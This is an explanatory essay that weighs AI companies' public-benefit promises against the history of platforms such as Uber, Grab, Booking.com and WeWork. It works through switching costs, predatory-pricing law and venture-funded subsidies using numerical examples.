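# Should AI companies' promises of benefit to users be trusted? The evidence from earlier platforms

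## What is the argument for distrusting AI companies' promises?

AI companies say their products will benefit everyone, and some have written this into their legal documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives its mission in *Our structure* as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly software that can do most of the work people now do with their minds. Two of OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Pachocki (2026), go further in *Built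 for broad benefit*, setting the company the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

Critics answer that the public has heard such promises before. Uber, Amazon, Google and Facebook also began with generous offers, and critics say each company treated people worse once they depended on it.

### Benefit now, lasting benefit, shared benefit

Statements like these run together promises that can easily come apart:

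- Users benefit now. Altman and Pachocki mention someone making sense of a medical bill or starting a small business. Researchers can check this today.
- Users will go on benefiting. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that users "should reliably be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks with our services". Nobody can check that yet, because it depends on what the company will charge and offer in years to come.
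- The benefit will be widely shared, including among people who never open a chatbot. Altman and Pachocki want everyone to have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates". An opportunity for a share is less than a share.

Sceptics accept that AI companies' products benefit users now. Their argument depends on this, because a poor offer would attract nobody, so the popularity of free chatbots doesn't refute it. Lasting benefit to users also wouldn't guarantee that the gains were widely shared, since a company could treat its subscribers well for decades while most of the money went to its owners. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its charitable foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

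### Enclosure

Some of the critics' vocabulary comes from the enclosure of the English commons. In *The Public Domain*, the Duke University law professor James Boyle (2008) recounts how, from the fifteenth century to the nineteenth, landowners fenced off land that villagers had shared and made it private property. He quotes an anonymous rhyme in which the law locks up whoever steals a goose from the common but leaves alone whoever steals the common from the goose. Defenders of enclosure replied that fenced land yielded more food, which may be true but doesn't settle who got the food.

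Boyle (2003), in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*, argued that a second enclosure was under way, this time of "the intangible commons of the mind". Governments were creating or extending intellectual property rights over things that people had regarded as common property or as impossible to sell.

*Surveillance in the digital enclosure* (2007), by the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, describes a different kind of enclosure, made up of online spaces that admit only people who "freely" submit to detailed monitoring (the quotation marks are his). In a passage quoted in Carrigan's *Is generative AI predicated on digital enclosure?* (2024), Andrejevic observes that casual talk used to vanish as people spoke it, whereas networked devices now record it for others to store and sort. Carrigan asks whether generative AI depends on that recorded talk. Andrejevic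 does not think consent settles the matter. In *Privacy, Exploitation, and the Digital Enclosure* (2009), he compares producing personal data to labour and asks regulators to look at who has the power to set the terms of access.

For digital services, enclosure means turning something people could freely use or leave into something one company controls and charges for. Twitter, for example, let outside programmers read and post tweets through a free interface for years, and some built apps that many users preferred to Twitter's own. In early 2023 the company banned those apps and began charging for most access to the interface.

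The comparison with land is imperfect because nobody has to sign up for a chatbot, whereas villagers lost their common land whether or not they dealt with the landowner. The comparison applies to a service only to the extent that leaving it has become difficult.

### What makes leaving expensive

A *platform* is a service that connects groups who need each other and sets the terms on which they deal. A shopping centre does this for shops and shoppers, and Uber does it for riders and drivers. Platforms usually have a *network effect*, which means the service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, becomes more useful as more of your friends get one. On Uber, each group also makes the service more valuable to the other, because more drivers mean shorter waits, which attract riders, and more riders attract drivers.

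A *switching cost* is the money, time, data or habits a customer loses by moving to a rival. Someone who changes banks, for example, may have to redirect a salary and a dozen bills. When switching costs are high enough, the seller can treat customers worse without losing them, which is called *lock-in*. *Multihoming*, or using several competing services at once, reduces lock-in. A driver with two ride-hailing apps open can take the better fare and loses little if one company cuts its pay.

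The essay *Enshittification* traces these forces through the history of Booking.com. In 2005 the travel site charged hotels a 12% commission for a listing. By 2019 many hotels were paying 25–30%, plus fees for a place near the top of the results. Hotels could list themselves on other sites too, but that was little help, because travellers were used to searching on Booking.com and a hotel that left could not take them along.

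One of the same essay's own cases suggests that the pattern can arise from lock-in alone, although the essay says it also requires network effects. Columbia House, an American record club, sold new members twelve records for a penny and bound them to buy eight more at two to three times the shop price. A record club doesn't get better for its members as more people join, so only the contract held them. This matters for AI because a chatbot is also useful to someone whose friends have never tried it.

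### Enshittification

The writer Cory Doctorow gave the decline of platforms its best-known name, *enshittification*, and described it in stages. A platform is good to its users at first, but once they are hooked, it treats them worse to please business customers such as advertisers and sellers. Then it squeezes those customers too, keeps the value for itself, and, in Doctorow's account, finally dies. According to an opinion piece on the website of VUB, a university in Brussels, Facebook at first carried posts from friends and family, and sponsored posts arrived as leaving came to mean losing one's social ties.

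The economist Paul Krugman thinks this account is too narrow. In *The General Theory of Enshittification*, he argues that any business with network effects, whether it runs a social network or sells electric cars, profits most by offering very good value while its customer base is growing and then exploiting that base through higher prices, lower quality or more advertising. Business schools teach the first stage as penetration pricing, which means charging little at first to win customers, whether or not this drives out rivals.

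Krugman built a small mathematical model of this that tracks a firm's price and the size of its customer base. Quality is fixed in the model, so the firm can exploit customers only through the price. The price starts low, then jumps all at once, and the customer base stops growing. He expects real companies to act more gradually and stealthily. He also doubts Doctorow's prediction that the platform eventually collapses. The firm in the model raises its price enough to stop growth but not enough to drive customers away, a result that resembles Facebook, where the number of users has levelled off without collapsing. This is arguably worse for users than a collapse, because a platform that stagnates never makes room for a better one.

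Krugman calls his title facetious and does not claim to offer a general theory. The firm in his model is also a monopolist. If it had a close rival, customers could switch when the price jumped, and the strategy might not be profitable.

### The argument in six premises and replies

Put together for AI, the sceptical case runs as follows, with the main reply after each step.

1. Investors pay for part of what early users receive. The VUB piece points out that the basic chatbots are free, puts the price of paid versions far below their cost, and gives OpenAI's loss for 2024 as $5 billion. In reply, a company can lose money on research and data centres while still earning a little on each customer, and not every AI company is burning cash: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion.

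2. Users come to depend on the product. OpenAI and Google have offered chatbots free to American universities, and Microsoft wants its Copilot assistant in as many workplaces as possible. The main reply comes, awkwardly for the sceptics, from the man who coined "enshittification". Chatbots have very low switching costs, writes Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*. He asked makers of AI-powered gadgets at a trade fair what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices, and every one of them told him they could switch with a click.

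3. Investors require a return. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and on the first day its shares briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion. Suppose a company loses $10 a month on a customer for two years. It must later earn $240 from that customer just to get level, before any profit. But the money could come from falling costs or from new customers instead of worse terms, and Altman does plan to drive the cost of AI infrastructure "way down". (Early investors can also profit by selling their shares before the company has earned anything back.)

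4. Earlier platforms in this position worsened their terms. Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, subsidised its passengers and drivers, bought Uber's business in the region in 2018, and then raised its commissions and fees, as *Enshittification* recounts. The reply is that critics pick the cases that fit, and that users may still be better off than they were before the platform existed, even on the later terms.

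5. AI companies are in this position now. Against that, a chatbot sold by subscription is barely a platform at all, since it connects its user to nobody. The likeness grows when a company brings in another paying group, as OpenAI has done by putting advertisements in ChatGPT.

6. So their promises are weak evidence of how they will behave. A promise is informative to the extent that a company that will keep it is likelier to make it than one that will not, and kind words cost either company nothing. Some promises are expensive to break or to make, though, and those deserve more weight. Anthropic has promised a fund for the public good at least 5% of its stock, and its founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

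The dependence premise matters more to the argument than the subsidy premise. A company that made money from its first day could still take advantage of customers who had no way to leave. Without dependence, the argument would have little force, because a cheap service that people can leave is more of a benefit to them than a risk.

People can also become dependent without any switching costs if the alternatives disappear. That is roughly what happened when Grab bought out its main competitor, and Doctorow fears the same in AI. He describes a race in which each new model draws away the previous leader's best customers, and Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) are only about four months behind the American frontier. He argues that the companies could escape this race if governments let them agree to slow down for the sake of safety and banned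 the Chinese models. He thinks the talk of dangerous superintelligence is hype meant to bring this about. That is a guess about motives, and plenty of people with no stake in AI companies also worry about superintelligence. But his economic point holds even if he is wrong about motives, because an agreement that slowed the race for good reasons would still leave customers with less competition to protect them.

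### Sincerity and ability

A company may not mean its promise, or it may later be unable to keep it. Critics often move between these two doubts without distinguishing them, but the evidence for each is different.

Krugman says the founders of the earlier platforms "were never nice guys", and that users who see the decline as a story of corruption are fooling themselves. He cites Doctorow's observation that Mark Zuckerberg ran Facebook both when it was good and when it was bad, and had taken investors' money very early on. If so, a founder's character, whether good or bad, is a poor guide to how a platform will treat its users. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". She expects the real test to come if doing good starts to cost money.

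OpenAI's change of mission supports both doubts. The older wording, which Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune, committed the company to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The current mission contains none of those phrases. The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) describes the change as an explicit signal that profit now ranks above safety, but acknowledges that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses the mission. A more charitable reading is that a company with investors to repay could no longer truthfully call itself unconstrained by returns. On either reading, OpenAI was able to drop its promise of evenly shared benefit by rewriting its mission. Altman has since written that the company's operating principles will change again, and has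 promised to be open about when and why. Anthropic's wording has changed less. Willison (2026) found that a 2021 document referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while every later one up to 2024 referred to humanity's long-term benefit.

AI companies may be unable to keep their promises even if they make them in good faith, and the companies partly concede this. Altman and Pachocki write that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow the development of its most powerful models unless the whole industry does.

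Companies also face pressure from their owners. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. The law for public benefit corporations is meant to let directors refuse such offers. Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", which it featured in its 2004 investor prospectus, did not give directors that freedom because it was not legally binding.

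Investors who want their money back give a company a reason to raise prices, while rivals that users can easily switch to give it a reason not to. But those same rivals make it harder to keep any promise that costs money and wins no customers. Kreps gives the example of safety, asking whether American companies will loosen their models' limits on dangerous questions when Chinese competitors answer almost anything. Fierce competition could therefore keep chatbots cheap and good for their users while making companies less likely to keep their promises to everyone else.

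## How can investors profit from selling below cost?

A company that sells a service below cost is passing investors' money to its customers. Investors agree to this because they expect to get more back. Costs may fall far enough for the low price to become profitable, which users have no reason to mind. The company can also charge users more once leaving has become difficult. Or the original investors can sell their shares to others who believe that users will pay more, and keep the profit even if prices never rise.

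### A two-year example

Suppose a service costs a company $10 a month to supply. The company charges $6 a month for the first year, while rivals charge $10. The user saves $4 a month, or $48 over the year, and the company loses the same amount.

By the end of the first year, the user has files in the service and habits that depend on it, and moving to a rival would take $60 worth of time and trouble. With this switching cost added to $120 in fees, a year with a rival would cost $180, or $15 a month, so the company can charge up to $15 a month before the user gains by leaving. At that price, the user overpays by $60 in the second year after saving $48 in the first. Over the two years, the user ends $12 worse off than someone who paid a rival $10 a month throughout, and the company ends $12 ahead.

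Whether this user is worse off depends on what we compare the outcome with. If the service is worth $25 a month to them, they are still better off paying $15 than going without. A platform can therefore benefit its users and still overcharge them.

The $12 loss also depends on what rivals do and when the user joins. The last column below again compares the user with someone who paid $10 throughout.

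| Situation | First-year price | Second-year price | User's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals stay at $10 | $6 | $15 | −$12 |
| Rivals bid for new customers | $5 | $15 | $0 |
| Rivals leave the market after the first year | $6 | $25 | −$132 |
| User joins in the second year | – | $15 | −$60 |

Rivals bidding for new customers know that a customer won today will overpay by $60 next year. A company that offers a $48 discount therefore loses the customer to one that offers $50, and the bidding continues until the discount reaches $60. The customer then pays $60 in the first year and $180 in the second, which together equal the cost of supplying two years of service.

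If a company's rivals have gone, its users have no alternative, and it can charge them as much as the service is worth to them. It can do this only until a new rival appears, and much of the dispute about predatory pricing is over how soon that would happen.

Switching costs alone don't hurt customers who join after the price rise, because they have no files in the service and can go straight to a rival at $10. They lose out if the rivals have left the market, or if a network effect means they have to use the service anyway. For example, a new recruit whose whole office uses the $15 service has to use it too, but never got the year at the low price.

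### Competition can hand the later profit back

The economics of switching costs starts with rivals bidding for a customer. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) models this with two identical firms, one customer and no binding promises about future prices. The winning firm later charges its cost plus the switching cost. Both firms foresee this, so competition pushes the opening price down to cost minus the switching cost, and over the two periods the customer pays no more than the service costs to supply. This rivalry protects even a customer who doesn't foresee the later price. Farrell and Klemperer say there is "nothing predatory" about the below-cost opening price.

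They also give a version in which new customers arrive every year and new firms can enter freely. Let *c* be the yearly cost of supply and *s* the switching cost. Let *k* be today's value of a dollar of next year's profit from a customer, after allowing for interest and for the chance that the customer leaves the market altogether. Then:

- new customers pay *c* − *ks*
- established customers pay *c* + (1 − *k*)*s*

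With the example's figures (*c* = $120, *s* = $60) and *k* at 0.8, new customers pay $72 a year, or $6 a month, and established customers pay $132, or $11 a month. Fierce competition would therefore produce an opening price of $6, but with a later price of $11 rather than $15. The later price is lower because a customer who leaves can get a newcomer's discount elsewhere.

A low price followed by a rise is therefore poor evidence that users have lost out. Better signs are how far the later price exceeds the cost of supply and whether rivals still offer discounts to people who switch.

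### Why users rarely get all of it back

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, warns that things "do not usually work so well". Most theoretical models, he reports, support the popular belief that switching costs raise firms' profits. The two surveys give several reasons:

- A company with many locked-in customers often earns more by charging them a high price than by fighting for new ones. Its rivals know this, so they needn't discount very hard either.
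- Customers who expect to be stuck look beyond today's price. If they suspect that a bargain will end in a price rise, the bargain attracts them less, and companies have less reason to offer it. Wariness is sensible for each customer but makes the discounts smaller.
- Companies may spend the money they expect to earn later on marketing instead of on discounts.
- A price can't easily go below zero. If leaving cost $150 instead of $60, full compensation would mean giving away a service that costs $120 and paying each user another $30 to join. Plenty of people would take the $30 and never come back. So where lock-in is severe, even a free first year may be too small a discount.

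Companies can also exploit locked-in customers by letting quality fall, as Farrell and Klemperer point out. A promise to hold the price at $10 gives customers little protection if the company can still make the service worse.

The theory is better developed than the evidence for it. Klemperer says there is little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits, and he relies on limited laboratory results instead. Researchers have done more to measure the switching costs themselves. One study that Farrell and Klemperer cite found that households changing their brand of breakfast cereal behaved as if the change cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. That estimate seems high, and Farrell and Klemperer caution that such studies assume buyers ignore the future.

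Network effects add a problem of fairness. Companies compete hardest for the early users who will attract everyone else, so early users get the discounts and later users pay the high prices. With switching costs alone, the same person gets the discount and overpays later. Klemperer adds that a strong network effect can make it nearly impossible for a new company to enter the market. A company can then more easily earn back what it spent driving out a rival, so it is more tempted to try.

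### Predatory pricing and the case against believing in it

*Predatory pricing* means charging less than cost to drive out rivals and then raise prices. *Recoupment* means earning back the losses through those higher prices. In the table, this happens when the price rises to $25.

For much of the twentieth century American courts took predation seriously. Then economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a rational company would hardly ever attempt it. John McGee made the case in 1958, in a study of the Standard Oil monopoly:

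- The predator loses more than its victims. With three quarters of the market and the same costs as its rivals, it loses three times as much as all of them together.
- Rivals can shut down during the price war and reopen when the price rises. High prices also attract new companies.
- Buying the rivals would be cheaper than ruining them. (Grab did this with Uber's business in Southeast Asia.)
- The usual story gives the predator a fortune from an existing monopoly, so it can't explain how a company gets a monopoly in the first place.

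In 1971, Roland Koller started with 123 court cases alleging predation and studied 26 that the accuser had won and that had adequate records. He found only seven real attempts at predation. Four worked, but only one did so by eliminating a rival. Koller conceded that predation ending in a merger or price-fixing seldom reaches court, because the parties are content, and that predation might be rare because it was illegal. The second possibility weakens his study as an argument for relaxing the law.

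Later economists found a gap in McGee's reasoning, which assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs. A bank can't easily tell whether a company's prices are low because it is efficient or because it is selling at a loss, so it may refuse to lend to a rival that could have survived. In Sacramento in the 1980s, a well-financed newcomer built a cable television network, but its backers stopped funding it after the incumbent cut prices drastically. Most economists now accept that predatory pricing can be rational, but American law still largely reflects the older view.

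### What the courts require

The leading American decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993). Liggett, a small cigarette company, had started selling plain-packet cigarettes at about 30% below the price of branded ones. Brown & Williamson was losing customers to them, so it brought out its own plain packets and undercut Liggett. Liggett sued, and the Court held that an accuser must prove two things:

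1. The price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs.
2. The seller had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses, including interest. (Under the main anti-monopoly statute, the standard is a "dangerous probability".)

The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months and had meant to harm competition. Liggett still lost because it could not show that Brown & Williamson was likely to recover its losses through higher prices. Brown & Williamson had only 11–12% of the cigarette market, so most of the benefit of higher prices would have gone to its competitors. For Brown & Williamson to break even, the industry would have had to earn about $9 in excess profit for every $1 the company had spent on selling below cost.

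The Court gave two main reasons for this strict test. First, honest companies also compete by cutting prices, so a court that mistakenly punishes a price cut keeps prices high. Second, if the seller never recoups its losses, its customers got cheap goods at its expense, which the Court called "a boon to consumers".

The law on predatory pricing offers little protection against lock-in. Take the user who pays $6 and then $15. The company sold below cost and more than earned its money back, but its rivals are all still in business, charging $10. Under *Brooke Group*, the low price must be capable of driving rivals out or making them raise their own prices, so a rival would probably have no case, even though the user is $12 worse off.

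EU law does not require proof that a company could recoup its losses, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *France Télécom v Commission* (2009), a case about below-cost broadband. Prices below average variable cost (roughly, what the company would save per unit by supplying less) normally count as abusive. Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

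But the EU rule applies only to dominant companies, as do the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026). A company with less than 40% of its market is generally unlikely to be dominant, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026). So a start-up can sell below cost while it is small, and may have stopped by the time it is dominant. An earlier draft of the guidelines would have let the Commission presume that predatory pricing harms competition unless the company proved otherwise. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission moved away from that general approach after heavy criticism.

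### Venture predation

The law professors Wansley and Weinstein (2023) argue in *Venture Predation* that a start-up's investors, unlike McGee's predator, can profit from predatory pricing before the company recoups its losses, by selling their shares. They call predatory pricing funded by venture capital *venture predation*, and offer Uber, WeWork and the scooter company Bird as examples.

Selling below cost suits venture capital funds because it can produce very fast growth without a better product. These funds invest money from pension funds, universities and similar institutions, and their managers typically keep 20% of the profits. A fund usually lasts ten years, which leaves each start-up about five or six years to grow before the fund must sell. Most start-ups disappoint, so one or two have to grow at least tenfold. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. If every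 company grows by half, the fund ends with $150 million. If nine fail and the tenth grows twentyfold, it ends with $200 million. The managers therefore have good reason to push all ten towards risky strategies such as selling below cost.

Founders agree to sell below cost partly because they can increasingly sell some of their own shares privately, long before the company goes public. One Silicon Valley lawyer said in 2021 that half of early funding deals included such a sale. A founder's wealth is mostly in one company, which ought to make the founder more cautious than the fund, but a founder who already has a few million dollars in the bank can afford to risk the rest.

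Rivals may give up when a private company sells below cost. The company doesn't have to publish its accounts, so rivals and their lenders may conclude that it has found a cheaper way to do business. Even if they suspect a subsidy, they may not want to fight a company whose investors seem willing to lose money for years.

**How early investors can sell at a profit.** Suppose a venture fund owns the company in the example, which has a million users, and covers its first-year loss of $48 million. At the end of the year, nobody knows whether the rivals will quit. If they do, the company can charge $25 a month and earn $180 million. If they don't, competition holds the price at $10 and it earns nothing (leaving switching costs aside). Buyers who think the odds are even should be willing to pay up to $90 million for the company. If the fund sells at that price, it makes $42 million whether or not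 the rivals quit.

Wansley and Weinstein's argument answers some of McGee's objections better than others. Venture capital funds the price war, and secrecy helps explain why victims can't borrow enough to survive. Neither explains why new rivals would stay away once the price rose. Wansley and Weinstein point to network effects and to the predator's reputation for ruinous price wars, but these might not keep rivals out. Their more important answer is that early investors can sell their shares before anyone finds out whether rivals will stay away.

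### Were the low prices paying for something real?

Low prices can also attract enough users to make a service cheaper to supply. Suppose serving a million users cuts the monthly cost per user from $10 to $5. The company can then keep its price at $6, earn $12 a year from each user and recover the $48 loss in four years.

Wansley and Weinstein accept that much below-cost pricing is innocent. A new platform may have to subsidise riders until there are enough of them to attract drivers, and Google offered its search engine free before it had advertising revenue. A free service isn't necessarily priced below cost either, since another group may be paying for it, as businesses pay to advertise on Google Maps. They consider below-cost pricing predatory when a company aims it at particular rivals and keeps it up for years.

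It seems more useful to ask whether each extra customer becomes cheaper to serve as a company grows than to ask how long it has sold below cost, because real savings can also take years to arrive. Wansley and Weinstein make this point about WeWork, which had to rent more floor space to make room for more members. A company in that position can't count on growth to turn its losses into profits, so it eventually has to raise its prices or find new investors.

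### Would later investors fall for it?

Early investors in venture predation need later investors to buy their shares, even though those buyers are often disappointed. Wansley and Weinstein argue that the mistake is clear only in hindsight, because monopolies are so profitable that even a small chance of one can justify a high share price. They admit that the strategy is vulnerable when a company goes public and has to disclose its finances, which is when WeWork collapsed. They also suspect that the strategy was easier in the late 2010s, when interest rates were low and venture funds had more money than good ideas to invest in.

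In the example, the fund can profit without anyone being fooled, because $90 million is a fair price at even odds. If buyers judge such odds correctly across many similar companies, users receive $48 million each time and overpay by $180 million half the time. Users therefore lose an average of $42 million per company, the same amount the fund gains. If the buyers are too optimistic and rivals almost never quit, users keep the $48 million and the buyers bear the loss.

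The investors in any one loss-making company can't both lose all their money and get it all back from users, though critics of such companies often predict both.

Still, some users can be harmed even if the company never recoups its losses. Suppose ten people each save $48 in the cheap year and then stop using the service, and five newcomers each overpay by $60 after the rivals have gone. Users as a group are $180 ahead and the company has not recouped, so the low prices were a "boon" to users overall, as the Supreme Court said. But the newcomers each lost $60 and got none of the earlier savings. Wansley and Weinstein would abolish the recoupment requirement for this sort of reason. Failing that, they would let an accuser meet it by showing that investors bought shares because they expected recoupment.

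A temporary price can also mislead people who plan around it. Wansley and Weinstein give the example of a taxi driver who buys a car because Uber's subsidised pay looks permanent, then can't afford it when the subsidy ends. Customers can make the same mistake. A small firm that reorganises its work around a $6 service may regret it when the price rises to $10, even though $10 only covers the cost of supplying the service.

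## What happened when Uber, WeWork and Bird stopped subsidising their customers?

Uber raised its fares, kept growing and eventually made a profit. WeWork and Bird lost their investors' confidence before they had any lasting hold over their customers. Critics of AI companies usually cite Uber, but all three used investors' money to subsidise customers in much the same way.

### From cheap rides to profit

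Uber started as a website for hiring black cars at one and a half times the price of a taxi. It began offering cheap rides after two rivals, Sidecar and Lyft, let drivers carry passengers in their own cars. By the time Uber went public in May 2019, it had raised about $24 billion privately. Wansley and Weinstein describe how it spent this money on bonuses for drivers and discounts for riders. A 2014 advertisement offered its standard service, uberX, at half the price of a taxi.

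Uber's operating losses from 2014 to 2018 were about $12 billion, and Fortune (2020) reported a loss of $8.5 billion for 2019. The company's accumulated deficit, meaning all its losses since it began minus any profits, was $32.8 billion at the end of 2022, according to the accounts in edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc*.

Uber's operating income turned positive in 2023, as Fortune (2024) reported. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber made an operating profit of $1.4 billion on bookings of $59.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), or about 34 cents on an average ride or delivery costing $14.59. Its accumulated deficit had shrunk to $10.6 billion by the end of 2025, though a single tax benefit of $4.9 billion accounts for about half of that year's improvement. Sixteen years after its founding, Uber still hadn't earned back its losses,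 even before interest.

The venture capital firm Benchmark, an early backer of Uber, invested $9 million in 2011 and made about $5.8 billion. Travis Kalanick, one of Uber's founders, sold $1.4 billion of shares the year before the company went public. Later investors did worse, at least at first. Bankers had talked of taking Uber public at $120 billion, but it was worth $69.7 billion at the end of its first day of trading, less than its last private valuation.

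Uber's growth also hurt taxi firms and drivers. In New York, ride-hailing apps' share of all taxi and ride-hailing trips rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020. Many cities fixed taxi fares by law, so taxi firms couldn't have matched Uber's prices even with investors willing to cover the losses. Some firms went bankrupt, and more than a dozen taxi drivers killed themselves. Wansley and Weinstein acknowledge that the old system had kept fares artificially high by limiting the number of taxis, and that ending it may have been good for society. But they doubt that ending it had to do so much harm to drivers who had obeyed the law.

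### Why did fares rise?

Between January 2018 and July 2021, the price of a ride on Uber and Lyft rose by 92%. A rough calculation suggests that the end of the subsidy explains only a small part of this rise, although critics often treat such increases as customers paying for the earlier low prices.

In 2017, Uber's customers paid $37 billion, according to Fortune (2018), and the company made an operating loss of $4.1 billion. So it spent about $1.11 for every dollar customers paid. If nobody had stopped riding, it could have covered its costs by charging 11% more. That figure is a worldwide average, and subsidies were surely larger in some cities than in others. The loss also included spending on self-driving cars, which did not make rides cheaper at the time.

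Much of the rest probably came from a shortage of drivers, the explanation given in the news report that Wansley and Weinstein cite for the 92% figure. When drivers are scarce, even a company with no market power has to raise fares to attract them.

Drivers don't seem to have received all the extra money, though. *FairFare* (2025) analyses trip records that American drivers pooled to help labour organisers. Uber and its competitors have a *take rate*, which is the share of each transaction that a platform keeps, and in these records it peaked around 2021–2022, at about the time fares were rising fastest. It then fell until early 2024 and rose again. A company that was steadily tightening its grip would not produce that pattern. The drivers themselves thought the take rate was 55%, when it was actually 33%. (They considered 21% fair.)

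### Drivers' pay and Uber's cut

The most detailed evidence on drivers comes from the UK, where people have a legal right to see the data companies hold about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers obtained the records with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

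Uber's British drivers used to pay a fixed commission of 20% until 2021 and 25% afterwards. In early 2023, Uber began introducing "dynamic pricing", which sets the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber says its share of fares has remained stable, and the average across trips did stay at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the rider had paid.

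Uber's average take rate can stay the same while Uber keeps more money, because it takes a bigger share of the more expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare. The average take rate is 25%, but Uber keeps £13 of the £40, compared with £10 at a flat 25%. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Dynamic pricing may not explain all of this rise, because the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes a year of the old 20% commission, and they don't describe either figure as adjusted for inflation.

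They also compared drivers' pay in the year before dynamic pricing with pay in the year after it, this time allowing for inflation:

| How working time is counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 an hour | £19.06 an hour | −14% |
| Only driving to and carrying passengers | £37.01 an hour | £35.91 an hour | −3% |

Uber prefers the second definition, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the first in 2021. Under the first definition, most of the fall came from longer waits between jobs. Drivers also pay for fuel, insurance and repairs out of these amounts. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

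The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who sign up with a campaigning group may have had more trouble with the company than most. Binns and colleagues also say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from other changes at the same time, such as the number of drivers. Some of the drivers they spoke to blamed a wave of new recruits.

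Uber doesn't pay drivers for waiting, so having more of them on the road costs it very little, and riders get picked up sooner. Riders' convenience therefore depends partly on drivers' unpaid time. This arrangement doesn't rely on investors' money, so it can continue long after the discounts have ended.

### What happened when Uber left Singapore

The effect of market power on fares is easiest to see when a city loses a competitor and everything else stays the same. Singapore came fairly close to this in 2018. On 26 March, Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab for 27.5% of Grab's shares, so Uber would share in any profit Grab made from having less competition.

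The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) opened an investigation the next day. In April, it ordered Grab to keep its base fares, surge-pricing cap and commission rates as they were before the sale. Riders still paid more because Grab cut its discounts. CCCS's *Notice of Infringement Decision* (2018) found that effective fares, meaning fares minus any promotions, rose by 10–15% between March and July.

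Grab and Uber replied that fares had been unsustainably low and would have risen anyway. CCCS responded by comparing Grab's own forecasts of how much funding it would need until 2021 with and without the sale. From the difference, CCCS estimated that the sale itself would raise effective fares by 20–30%. The forecast without the sale already allowed for any fare rise that would have been needed even with competition, so the difference should reflect only the loss of a competitor.

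Grab objected that some of the funding was for its payments business, but CCCS found that the payments funding was the same in both scenarios. CCCS also quoted the consultants Charles River Associates, who said in a report that there was "no denying" that smaller promotions and incentives since Uber's exit had increased Grab's profit margins.

The forecasts are better evidence of the sale's effect than the 10–15% rise. CCCS had no similar city that kept both companies to compare with Singapore, and Grab was already reducing its discounts before the sale. CCCS says the discounts fell faster after the sale, but it compared the four months after with only three months before. The published decision also blacks out the dollar amounts, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

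Riders had few alternatives. CCCS's *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018) put Grab's market share at around 80% and described exclusive agreements with taxi companies, car rental firms and some drivers. These agreements kept many drivers from working with a new competitor.

CCCS fined Grab S$6,419,647 and Uber S$6,582,055, according to The Sun's *Singapore fines Grab & Uber S$13m for merger that harms competition*. The two companies seem to have expected fines, since they had already agreed how to divide them. CCCS also ordered Grab to drop its exclusive agreements. Grab paid without contesting the decision (CCCS 2021), while Uber appealed and lost. CCCS lifted its orders on Grab in November 2020, after new regulations barred ride-hailing companies from preventing their drivers from working for other companies.

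The case that Uber has market power over riders is weaker in the United States. Uber's share of the American ride-hailing market fell from more than 90% in early 2015 to about 76% by 2023, with Lyft holding the rest. Lyft gained customers when a series of scandals damaged Uber's reputation, so riders could evidently switch. Uber's operating profit of 34 cents on a $14.59 booking also doesn't look like the result of monopoly pricing, although that figure includes food delivery and every country where Uber operates.

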